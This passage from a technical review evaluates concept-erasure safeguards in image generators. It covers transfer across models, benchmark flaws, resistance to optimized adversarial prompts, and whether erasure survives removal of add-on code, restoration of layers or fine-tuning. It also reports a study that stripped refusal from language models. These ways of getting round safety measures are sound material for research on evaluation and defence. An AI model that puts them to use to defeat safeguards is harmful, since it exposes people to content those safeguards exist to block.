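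These totals are also a poor test of whether SAeUron carries over, because even on its original U-Net it had little effect on most I2P categories, though it removed nudity well. The sexual prompts are a fairer test, and the port did badly on them too. The share of unsafe images fell only from 16.49% to 14.93% on FLUX.1-dev and from 29.63% to 26.06% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The port of SAeUron comes from researchers proposing a competing method, who had little reason to tune it carefully. They say they adapted it to the new architecture but give almost no details, and don't report which features they suppressed or how strongly. The missing details matter because an SAE trained on FLUX.1 can end up with almost all its features dead, leaving few to suppress, unless the activations are rescaled first.

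Other baselines also gave inconsistent results across models. SAFREE, which filters unsafe directions out of the encoded prompt, raised both rates on FLUX.1-dev and lowered both on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Either the two transformers differ greatly or the ports vary in quality.

Kumar and colleagues made a second port, also as a baseline for their own method, BLOCK, and got better results. They used SAeUron to remove styles and objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their image classifier recognised the intended style in 62.1% of the unmodified model's images and in 33.5% after they applied SAeUron. For objects, the rate fell from 94.3% to 35.6%, while the classifier still recognised 90.1% of the objects that should have stayed. BLOCK was only 3 to 4 percentage points better at removing both styles and objects.

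Suppressing SAE features can work in a diffusion transformer, at least for styles and objects. It works less well than on the U-Net, where SAeUron's unlearning accuracy (UA) for objects was 78.82%, compared with 64.45% on the transformer. The classifiers differ, but both recognise objects reliably in unmodified images, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Reusing a vector or dictionary in another model

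The clearest case of a trained part that carries over is SHIFT. Konovalova and colleagues computed steering vectors on FLUX.1 schnell and used them unchanged on FLUX.1-dev:

| Test on FLUX.1-dev | Unmodified | Vectors from dev | Vectors from schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections, with gate | 605 | 152 | 156 |
| Nudity detections, without gate | 605 | 79 | 83 |
| CLIP score for Snoopy, without gate | 27.43 | 16.42 | 17.01 |
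| Images recognised as Van Gogh's style | 68.33% | 10.00% | 20.00% |

For nudity and Snoopy, vectors taken from another model work almost as well as the model's own. They lose more of their effect in the style test, but keep most of it. When used to erase all seven I2P categories together, they reduced the share of flagged images from 38.42% to 15.37%, but also lowered the CLIP score from 30.91 to 28.58.

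Konovalova and colleagues also compared the nudity directions from the two versions. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.709 over the 19 double-stream blocks and was never below 0.537. The similarity to the direction for a different concept was 0.251, and for two random directions it would be close to zero. The borrowed direction is therefore clearly related to the target version's own direction, but not identical to it.

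The two versions of FLUX.1 have the same layout, the same text encoders and vectors of the same length. Unrelated generators lack this shared design. A vector for FLUX.1's residual stream has 3,072 numbers, so it cannot be added to a layer of another width. Even between models of equal width, a vector may not transfer, because training can assign the same concept to different directions in different models. If Cubism is (0.6, 0.8) in one model and (−0.8, 0.6) in another, the two directions are perpendicular, so subtracting the first model's vector in the second model would remove no Cubism and might remove something else.

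Konovalova and colleagues don't claim to have reused the FLUX.1 vectors when they moved on to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Reusing a vector there would require learning a map between the two models' activation spaces from examples. For dictionaries, Xue and colleagues cite research on "universal" SAEs that align concepts across models, but SafeDIG doesn't use one.

Dictionaries follow the same pattern as vectors. Surkov and colleagues could use the same dictionary for SDXL Turbo and its parent model, but trained a new one for FLUX.1. BLOCK needs new transcoders for each backbone.

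As Kim and Ghadiyaram pointed out, text encoders are a partial exception, because generators that share an encoder could share a dictionary. The strength of the edit might still need tuning, because each backbone responds differently to a changed encoding.

### Why scores from different generators are hard to compare

UnlearnCanvas, the main benchmark for styles and objects, doesn't work properly on newer generators. Kumar and colleagues ran its classifiers on images from four unmodified models:

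| Model | Style recognised | Object recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 5.3% | 95.3% |
| Infinity-8B | 6.1% | 95.0% |

The benchmark's object classifier still works on images from newer models, but its style classifier does little better than guessing. The style classifier learned to recognise the commercial filters used to make the benchmark's pictures. A newer model generates Cubism as it appeared in that model's training data, and the classifier doesn't recognise it. Unlearning accuracy counts every unrecognised style as a success, so FLUX.1-dev would score about 98% for styles with nothing erased, which is higher than the 95.80% SAeUron scored on the benchmark's own model.

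Replacing the classifier with LLaVA reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since unlearning accuracy for styles on FLUX.1-dev is still 68.2% before any erasure. A fairer comparison uses the share of recognisable images that erasure removes. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, BLOCK lowers recognition from 62.1% to 30.4%, a relative drop of 51%.

| Model | Recognised before | Recognised after BLOCK | UA | Share removed |
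|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 31.8% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 64% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 13.2% | 86.8% | 66% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 14.6% | 85.4% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 30.4% | 69.6% | 51% |

BLOCK removes styles best from FLUX.1-dev when measured by unlearning accuracy, but it does best on Infinity-8B when measured by the share removed, with FLUX.1-dev third. Kumar and colleagues name Watercolor as one of their ten styles, but the options they gave LLaVA included Picasso instead. If they did test Watercolor, LLaVA could not have given that answer for any image, so the style's removal would have counted as perfect.

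Nudity counts vary between papers even for unmodified models. Konovalova and colleagues report 605 exposed body parts for FLUX.1-dev on the I2P prompts, while Zhou and colleagues' counts for FLUX add up to 857. Both used NudeNet with the same confidence threshold, so the gap may come from differences in image size, software or sampling settings. Generators also differ in how much nudity they produce before any intervention. Uni-AdaVD reduced detections on Switti-AR from only 86 to 31, and left 26 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which started with more.

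Most of these comparisons use FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024. Xue and colleagues also tested Qwen-Image, a 2025 generator, but only without a defence. On I2P, it produced at least one unsafe image for 75.73% of prompts, compared with 53.97% for FLUX.1-dev. On 1,680 harmful prompts from MM-SafetyBench, which covers subjects such as fraud and physical harm, the figures were 86.07% for Qwen-Image and 43.12% for FLUX.1-dev. A defence for Qwen-Image would therefore have more unsafe content to remove than one for FLUX.1-dev, and SafeDIG's results on the older models don't show whether SafeDIG could remove it.

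## How well the interventions hold against adversarial prompts

The prompts in the earlier tests came from benchmark templates or from people who were not trying to get around an erasure. An adversarial prompt is chosen to bring an erased concept back, and it may not mention the concept at all. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that produce the concept (or of the resulting images that show it). For objects, they usually report unlearning accuracy (UA) instead, which falls when an attack works.

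Four tests are standard, and they assume different kinds of access:

- Ring-A-Bell assumes no access to the defended model. It measures how often prompts prepared in advance restore the concept.
- MMA-Diffusion, in its text-only form, assumes access to a text encoder but not to the defended generator. It measures how often prepared prompts produce sexual images.
- P4D assumes access to the internals of the defended model. It measures how often a search finds a prompt that restores the concept.
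- UnlearnDiffAtk assumes access to the weights and gradients of the defended model. It measures how often a set of prompts restores the concept before and after someone tunes each prompt to that model.

### Reused and optimized prompts

Adversarial prompts can be made on another model and reused against the defended one, or optimized using feedback from the defended model itself. A reused prompt may fail because the defence stopped it or because it depended on quirks of the model it was made for. Only optimized prompts test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

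Erasure methods can fail far more often when an attacker adapts the prompts to them. Cywiński and Deja list results for 143 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nudity. With MACE, a fine-tuning method, 9.10% of these prompts still produced nudity as written, and 74.57% did after UnlearnDiffAtk had tuned them. For SAFREE, which filters the encoded prompt, the share rose from 26.06% to 85.59%. Testing only the original prompts would therefore greatly overstate how well MACE holds against an attacker who adapts. In a results table, "P4D" or "UnlearnDiffAtk" can mean either the full search or just a published list of prompts, so the name of a test is not enough to interpret a score.

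Which kind of prompt matters more depends on the attacker. Xiahou and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. Users of an online service can only send prompts and see the resulting images, so they can reuse prompts or keep trying new ones, but they cannot compute gradients. Someone who downloads the model can compute gradients, but could also delete an attached sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is less work than attacking it. Optimized attacks are still a useful worst case for an online service, because if the service runs a public model, an attacker could build a similar defence, tune prompts against it and reuse them on the service.

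### Why an internal filter might hold, and how a prompt could avoid it

Fine-tuning a model to produce an ordinary painting when prompted with "Van Gogh" may leave its ability to paint like Van Gogh intact, so a different prompt can still produce the style. Cywiński and Deja say that such methods mostly mask a concept. An SAE in the image backbone should be more robust because it detects the concept in the network's activations during image generation, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

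Kim and colleagues tested SAEParate on ordinary rewordings, which were not chosen to defeat the erasure. After erasing combinations such as dogs in the Cartoon style, they changed the sentence template, replaced object names with synonyms and described the styles in other words. Unlearning accuracy (UA) fell from 86.2% to 81.3%, while the scores for preserving related images barely changed.

A filter also leaves the model able to generate the concept, and an attacker can look for prompts that do not trigger it. SAeUron's rule is hard to evade through the target feature alone. In the earlier Cubism example, the rule acts on any patch where the feature exceeds 0.03, while the feature reaches 5 in a clearly Cubist patch. A prompt that kept the feature below the threshold could add only a trace of Cubism.

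But the same direction can also get through in the reconstruction error. Suppose a patch has strengths of 7 for cat, 6 for night and 5 for Cubism, and the SAE keeps only the two largest features. The code then contains only cat and night, so the rule has no Cubism feature to suppress. Cubism remains in the error at strength 5, and SAeUron adds the error back, so the patch keeps all of its Cubism. In the real dictionary, 32 features are active at once, so a strong style feature would seldom drop out this way. Objects have more ways to get through, because their parts are spread over many features and other blocks also help to draw them.

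Methods that intervene only on some prompts have a similar gap. ItD edits a prompt only if suppressing the chosen features changes its encoding enough. At a strength of −2, suppressing one feature with value s produces a change with squared length 9s². If the threshold were 50, a prompt with a feature value of up to 2.35 would pass through unedited. SHIFT likewise misses prompts that do not resemble the concept's name, unless the operator turns off the gate.

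Concept Steerers, CASteer and ActErase do not depend on detecting a suspicious prompt, so evading detection would not defeat them. Exaggerating the concept could work against Concept Steerers, which subtracts the same amount from every prompt. If it subtracts 2, a prompt with a concept strength of 6 still has 4 left. Exaggeration would not help against CASteer, which turns 6 into −6, or against ActErase, which overwrites selected activations however large they are. An attacker would instead have to express the concept along a different direction for CASteer or through different activations for ActErase. These are predictions from the formulas, and testing how easily such prompts can be found would require attacks optimized against each method.

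### What happens under attack

The next table shows how often the erasure held before and after each attack, measured as UA for objects and as 100% minus the attack success rate for nudity. PER is the method that replaces patches instead of suppressing features. "Full" access means the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients.

| Method | Backbone | Target | Test | Access | Before | After |
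|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 100% | 98.6% |
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron with PER | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 84.6% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia with PER | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 91.1% | 56.2% |
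| SAEParate | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | UnlearnDiffAtk | Full | 94.9% | 49.7% |
| SAeUron | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | Ring-A-Bell | None | 82.0% | 79.9% |
| SAEParate | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Objects | Ring-A-Bell | None | 93.6% | 92.8% |

Ring-A-Bell hardly affects either method, while UnlearnDiffAtk lowers UA for objects by 35 to 56 points. The attacker's access probably explains part of this gap, but the number of attempts also differs. UnlearnDiffAtk runs for up to 40 rounds and counts as successful if any round works, whereas a prepared prompt is normally tried only once.

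The four rows for SAeUron and SAEmnesia under UnlearnDiffAtk allow the fairest comparison, since Cassano and colleagues used the same objects, classifier and attack settings for all of them. SAEmnesia holds up better than SAeUron, but adding PER lowers both methods' scores under attack. Cassano and colleagues emphasise the size of the drop, which PER reduces from 40.1 to 34.9 points for SAEmnesia. However, SAEmnesia starts 6.5 points lower with PER than without it, so it still ends up 1.3 points lower. For SAeUron, PER also makes the drop larger.

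This is expected, because PER uses the same features to find the object. If a prompt keeps those features' activations low, PER leaves the patches unchanged, as suppression does. Widening the mask by a second patch made little difference, with final scores of 28.8% for SAeUron's features and 54.6% for SAEmnesia's.

Kim and colleagues compare SAEParate only with SAeUron in these tests, and SAEParate performs much better. After UnlearnDiffAtk, SAEmnesia scores 57.5% and SAEParate scores 49.7%. These two results come from different papers, so the order could change in a direct test, but there is no sign that separating concepts more cleanly, as SAEParate does, made the erasure harder to attack than giving each concept one feature, as SAEmnesia does.

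The optimized attacks may also be weaker than they look. Kim and colleagues say that UnlearnDiffAtk uses gradients from the target diffusion model, which could mean the model with or without its SAE. Leaving the SAE out of the gradient would give the attacker less information. Including it would also limit the attack, because a gradient describes only small, smooth changes, and an SAE's output can jump. In the Cubism example, the feature comes out at −2 if it is just large enough to stay in the code, but passes through at 5 if it is slightly too small. The gradient on either side doesn't capture this jump. An attack designed for such jumps might find more prompts that work.

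### The conflict over SAeUron

The first version of the SAeUron paper reported a minimal drop under UnlearnDiffAtk and called the method highly robust. Cassano and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both report a fall from 83.7% to 34.2%, which seems to contradict this. Their figures agree to the decimal, so they probably come from a single measurement. Both teams were also promoting competing methods.

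The final version of the SAeUron paper resolves most of the conflict. Its main text still describes a minimal drop, but in a new appendix Cywiński and Deja report that they "also" attacked object erasure, and that UA dropped significantly. The main result is therefore presumably about styles, although they don't say so. Styles and objects could easily differ this much, for the same reasons that objects are harder to erase. The later papers tested objects, for which all three teams found a large drop.

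It is still disputed whether the objects really came back. Cywiński and Deja argue that they mostly did not. The classifier has to pick one of the 20 objects even for an empty scene, and the attack counts as a success as soon as one answer happens to be the erased object.

Chance alone could produce a drop of this size. If each label were an independent random choice among 20, one attempt would hit the target 5% of the time, and 40 attempts would hit it at least once 87% of the time. About 17 such attempts would lower UA from 83.7% to 34.2%. Real attempts are not independent, because the prompts resemble each other and a classifier may give similar empty scenes the same label. The calculation shows only that it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the erased object returned or the classifier chose its label by chance.

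As further evidence, Cywiński and Deja show image pairs for four objects, including flames and statues, in which the object is absent both before and after a successful attack. The average CLIP score, which they used to measure how well the images matched the object's name, rose only from 0.2329 to 0.2403.

Erasing Snoopy from FLUX.1 schnell with SHIFT lowered the CLIP score by 0.093. If a returning object raised the score by the same amount here, the average increase of 0.0074 would mean that the object returned in about one image in 12. This estimate is rough because the model and concepts differ, and because a word like "Architectures" may fit many images whether or not a building is the main subject. Still, it is far below the half or so of images that the drop in UA seems to imply.

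The random-label explanation is therefore plausible, and 34.2% is probably too pessimistic. The erasure may still be weaker under attack than it was before, since four examples are few and an average can hide some objects that return often. A classifier with a "none of these" option would give a better estimate. So would a control that made the same number of random changes to each prompt, because any hits from UnlearnDiffAtk beyond the control's would be due to the attack. The same doubt applies to the other object scores in the table, since they come from the same kind of classifier.

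The nudity test avoids the problem of forced choices, because the detector can report that an image contains no nudity. With SAeUron, none of the 143 prompts produced nudity before tuning and two did afterwards. The share of prompts that produced nudity rose from 7.75% to 21.13% for AdvUnlearn, which was designed to resist such attacks, and from 20.42% to 76.05% for ESD. All of the methods face the same prompts, so this is a reasonable comparison and the best evidence for SAeUron's robustness.

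The evidence for SAeUron's robustness still has two weaknesses. SAeUron's lead over the fine-tuning method EraseDiff is too small to be meaningful, because EraseDiff's attack success rate of 2.11% amounts to about three successful prompts, compared with two for SAeUron. A detector also finds nothing in a ruined image, so a low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if the images still show what the rest of the prompt asked for.

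### Diffusion transformers and distilled models

All the optimized attacks in the table ran against U-Nets, so they do not show how well an SAE inside FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5 would resist such attacks. One reason to expect it to do worse is that these transformers update text and image tokens together, as Kim and colleagues point out. If the SAE removes a concept from the image tokens, the text tokens still carry it and can reintroduce it in a later block. Kim and colleagues made a preliminary version of SAEParate for a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, but their attack tests use the UnlearnCanvas objects.

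SafeDIG, which can place its SAE inside a FLUX.1 block, would be a natural target for an optimized attack. Reused prompts, such as those from MMA-Diffusion, only test it against attacks that weren't designed for it. An attacker also may not need a special prompt. Even with SafeDIG, over a third of the ordinary I2P prompts gave at least one unsafe image out of ten, so an attacker can often succeed by generating more images.

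Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Infinity, and report that it still removes concepts well under several kinds of adversarial prompt. They describe the layer it replaces as one that every prompt must pass through. But the new layer still passes on whatever BLOCK did not redirect. Some I2P prompts already produce nudity on FLUX.1-dev despite BLOCK, and an attacker could start from those.

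Xiahou and colleagues also claim robustness to adversarial prompts for Concept Acupuncturist on SDXL-Turbo. The method retrains one block to imitate the SAE's edits, so there is no filter for an attacker to avoid at generation time. Its weakness should therefore resemble that of fine-tuning, because the block was trained on a small set of prompts and an unusual prompt may give it inputs outside its training. The attacker in their online scenario sees only prompts and images. Robustness against that attacker would be useful to a company running SDXL-Turbo as a service, but it would not rule out a MACE-like collapse once someone can tune prompts to the retrained model.

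## Whether the erasure survives when the weights are public

SAeUron, CASteer and SHIFT run as extra code alongside the generator and leave its weights unchanged. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that code out, so they don't need adversarial prompts to get around the erasure. Konovalova and colleagues therefore limit SHIFT to hosted services and describe it as a complement to methods that change the weights. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) call such add-ons fragile for the same reason in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) also make this point in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, citing a 2022 tutorial on removing a safety filter "in 5 seconds".

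The erasure these add-ons provide does not last when someone has the model's files and can change its code or weights. Kumar and colleagues sort erasure methods by this property, listing SAeUron and Safe Latent Diffusion as not permanent, and ESD and UCE as permanent. The distinction is not always clear, since their table lists Receler, which attaches small trained modules to the U-Net, as permanent, but their text says that users can simply remove the modules.

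### Three ways to offer a model

How much persistence matters depends on what outsiders can get hold of.

| Setting | What outsiders have | An add-on | An edit in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Prompts and images | Works while the provider runs it | Works |
| New model, released only in edited form | The edited weights | Can be left out | Has to be undone or trained away |
| Edited copy of a public model | The edited and the original weights | Can be left out | Can be avoided by using the original |

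Persistence is not an issue in a hosted service, and an add-on is often the better choice there because the provider can adjust it for each prompt. A service that lets customers fine-tune the model is a mixed case because customers change the weights without seeing them.

In the third setting, no edit to the copy can stop someone who wants the concept, because the original still exists. The edited copy can still be useful to people who don't want the concept, such as a school that wants to avoid accidental nudity.

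Whether the erasure survives therefore matters most for a new model whose original weights stay private. But researchers have mostly tested erasure on models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, whose original weights are public, so their results can only suggest what would happen with such a model.

### What can be folded into the weights

Some activation edits can be written into the weights, after which there is no extra code to remove. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W and adds a bias b, so its output is y = Wz + b. Subtracting a constant αv from every output gives

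y − αv = Wz + (b − αv)

The developer can store b − αv as the new bias and release the model without steering code. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. That is true of the matrix W, which always maps zero to zero, so a layer without a bias would need one added. Concept Steerers could be stored in a bias if it subtracted the same vector from every token.

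A projection removes whatever amount of the concept is present, so it depends on the activation, but only in a linear way. If v has length 1 and the layer has no bias,

y − v(v·y) = (I − vvᵀ)y = (I − vvᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix. The developer can therefore replace W with W' = (I − vvᵀ)W. (A bias, if there is one, is multiplied by the same factor.)

For example, let the Cubism direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), as before, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The input (3, 1) then produces (7, 1), the activation of the Cubist cat. The new matrix W' has the rows (1.28, 0.16) and (−0.96, −0.12), and the same input produces (4, −3), the cat without Cubism. No input can give this layer's output a component along v, because both columns of W' are perpendicular to v.

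Gaintseva and colleagues describe this way of merging CASteer into the weights of Stable Diffusion XL and SANA. It works in these models because each cross-attention block ends in a matrix multiplication with no bias, and because they use one steering vector per layer for all denoising steps. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so generation is no slower.

The strength of the edit affects how much information is lost. At strength 1, the edit removes the layer's original output along v from the file, and nobody could calculate it from W' alone. At strength 2, which CASteer uses in its main tests, the projection becomes a reflection. Applying the same reflection again restores W, so the edited matrix still contains all the information that W did.

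### Why most of the methods cannot be folded

A matrix that turns x into y must also turn −x into −y. At strength 2, CASteer's clipped rule changes a Cubism value of 5 to −5 but leaves −5 unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues note that clipping rules out the matrix form. Removing clipping made erasure less effective in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 12 nudity detections instead of 7.

Other methods have different obstacles:

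| Method | Can it be folded exactly? | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| CASteer on SDXL and SANA, without clipping | Yes | – |
| CASteer on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | Different vector at each denoising step |
| RASteer | No | Clipping |
| SHIFT | No | Strength depends on the prompt and a classifier |
| Uni-AdaVD | No | Strength depends on the similarity to the concept |
| SAeUron, SAEmnesia, SAEParate | No | TopK and a threshold for each feature |
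| ItD | No | TopK and a decision about each prompt |

TopK compares each feature with the others in the same patch, which no fixed matrix can do. Without TopK and the threshold, the suppression of a single feature could be folded into the weights, because the feature's value would be a dot product with the activation. But the edit would then also change the many patches where the feature is weak or negative, which the threshold would otherwise leave unchanged.

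FLUX.1 poses another problem because its blocks multiply each update by gating factors after the last matrix, and these factors vary with the prompt and the denoising step. Suppose a folded projection produces (4, −3), which has a Cubism strength of 0. If the gate multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 0.5, the result is (4, −1.5), which has a Cubism strength of 1.2. The gate would rescale a folded bias in the same way. Editing after the gate avoids this but requires extra code, which a user could delete.

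A developer can also train the weights to imitate an edit that cannot be folded into them, as Concept Acupuncturist does with one block of SDXL-Turbo. The trained weights only approximate the edit, and later training could undo it, as with any other weight edit.

### Whether a folded edit survives fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues tested whether edits to a model survive fine-tuning, using five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which made the models comply. They folded this edit into the matrices that write to the residual stream, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data, as a customer might.

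The edit cut the models' average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset raised the rate to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals. After reinforcement learning on different data, the rate was 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two training methods, because the data and settings also differed. A second edit, which shortened the models' answers, kept 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, though the effect disappeared in one model.

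The edit was still in the weights. Fine-tuning restored, on average, only 0.4% of what the projection had removed, so it had given the models another way to refuse. Checking that a folded edit is still in the file is therefore a poor test of whether it still works.

Glass and colleagues tested only language models, so image generators may behave differently. But the result suggests that someone who fine-tunes an edited generator on their own pictures could accidentally bring back an erased concept, especially if a few of the pictures contain it.

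### Post-training that works like steering

A weight change can differ little from a steering vector. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied public models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as writing legible text in images. They froze the original models and added constant vectors to the block outputs, fitted to make each original model's predictions match those of its improved version.

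The vectors were the same for every prompt and every token in a stream, yet they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement on six image models based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they had 0.29 million parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the weight update they approximated.

A constant vector can't contain the words a particular prompt specifies, so the frozen model must supply them. Most of the effect reached the image through the text tokens. When Meral and colleagues had the image tokens attend to the unsteered text tokens instead, only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering remained.

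If safety training also amounts mostly to a constant shift, the model may still hold the concept even though the training changed its weights. Meral and colleagues did not test erasure, however, and constant vectors did less well at imitating fine-tuning that taught a model a new subject. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than an ordinary weight update with the same number of parameters.

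The study also suggests that CASteer and SHIFT, which both average the differences between activations, may not be using the best vectors. When Meral and colleagues computed their vectors by averaging instead of fitting, they recovered only 12.2% to 79.0% of the gain on the six image models.

### Is BLOCK permanent?

BLOCK replaces the layer between the text encoder and the backbone with a transcoder. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as "non-removable even under white-box access", meaning access to the model's code and weights.

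Replacing the layer prevents the simplest form of removal. A user can delete SAeUron's code and still have a complete generator, but without BLOCK's transcoder the backbone doesn't receive the prompt in a usable form. Swapping in a different copy of the text encoder doesn't undo the erasure, because the transcoder comes after it.

BLOCK does not prevent someone from putting the original layers back. Kumar and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and two Infinity models, all of which have public original weights. BLOCK changes nothing else in the generator, so restoring the replaced layers would restore the concept completely, and it is wrong to call the erasure "non-removable" for these models.

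The claim is more plausible for a new model whose original layer was never published, because the release would then lack the old output for the concept. But the text encoder would still represent the concept and the backbone could still draw it, so only the connection between them would be gone. The short training times for BLOCK's transcoders show that a layer of this kind takes little compute to train, at least when the original layer's outputs are available to copy. Training one without them would be harder, but these experiments don't show how much harder.

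Kumar and colleagues tested only prompt-based attacks and did not try retraining the transcoder or the backbone. Some of the prompt-based attacks still worked. P4D, for example, succeeded 35.61% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5, down from 67.34% on the unmodified model. They acknowledge that their tests do not guarantee robustness, but they do not list retraining or restoring the original layer among their limitations.

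BLOCK is better described as built in than permanent. Someone who uses the edited model as supplied gets the erasure without installing anything, which is an advantage over SAeUron. A folded projection has the same advantage and also runs in existing software, whereas a transcoder needs its own code.

### Avoidance and destruction

Methods that change the weights directly don't necessarily remove a concept either. Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept however it is prompted.

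To tell them apart, they erased ten objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven weight-editing methods, then tried to recover each concept in several ways:

- They learned a text embedding that made the edited model produce the concept.
- They let the original model run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finish the image.
- They added extra noise during generation, so that the model could wander into images it would normally avoid.

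The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Finished image | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
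| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt simply names the concept. UCE and ESD-x, a version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers, mostly make the model avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept, comes closest to destroying it but also does the most damage to other concepts.

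The tests differ in how much they help the model produce the concept. In the second, the original model has already begun to draw the concept, so some of the recovered content comes from outside the edited model. In the third, Lu and colleagues made several images and kept the one that best matched the concept, which raises the score. They also had the models fill in a masked part of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of these pictures, but it also saw the unmasked part, so those figures are weak evidence that the concept survived erasure.

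No single test was enough to show that a concept had been erased. Task Vector resisted attacks that used learned embeddings well, but a model edited with it could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting.

By this distinction, the activation edits are all forms of avoidance, because the backbone keeps its original weights. BLOCK is also a form of avoidance. A folded projection does destroy a single direction in the edited layers, but other layers may still carry the concept.

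### An audit with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can also help test whether a model still contains a concept after erasure. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used them in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* to audit six weight-editing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The audit covered 13 concepts: four objects, four styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

Shi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. Using SAEs trained on the original model's activations, they identified the features that responded less to the concept after the erasure. They combined 30 of these features into a fixed set of directions, added them to the edited model's activations, and checked whether the concept returned in new scenes. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen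 features.

Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 were suitable for the test. The others had too few cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited model did not. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it significantly more often than with random features and by at least 20 percentage points.

| Concepts | Combinations tested | Recovered |
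|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Styles and copyrighted content | 39 | 14 |
| All | 67 | 40 |

Where a method edits the model may affect whether the erasure survives. Five of the six methods change only cross-attention weights, and 35 of their 54 combinations were recovered. For ESD-u, which does not change those weights, 5 of 13 were recovered.

The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues ran every test with two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted a success under either one. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37 successes. Shi and colleagues also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call this part of the study exploratory.

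Two new tests with settings fixed in advance gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%, down from 76% in the exploratory test), compared with none of 48 for random features. This difference is below the 20-point margin. For a dog breed erased from FLUX.1-schnell, the corresponding counts were 11 and 8 out of 48, so there is little evidence yet that the audit works on a transformer.

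The detector can also give false positives on fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. Human ratings offer some reassurance. For cats erased with UCE, raters judged that 10 of 20 sampled images showed both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

A successful recovery is harder to interpret, because the added directions come from the original model and can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. If cats return, the edited model can still turn the right internal signal into a cat, which should not be possible if the erasure worked by destruction, but this doesn't prove that the model kept its own knowledge of cats. A failed recovery is weaker evidence, because other directions might have worked. For example, a plain average difference between activations brought styles back more often than the SAE features did (in 37% of images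 compared with 24%, under one of the two rules).

Changing the weights again is a stronger test than adding directions. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training restored erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. Tae, Zhang and colleagues did not test BLOCK or a folded steering vector, and neither did Shi and colleagues or Lu and colleagues, so no one has yet measured how long those edits would last in a released image generator.
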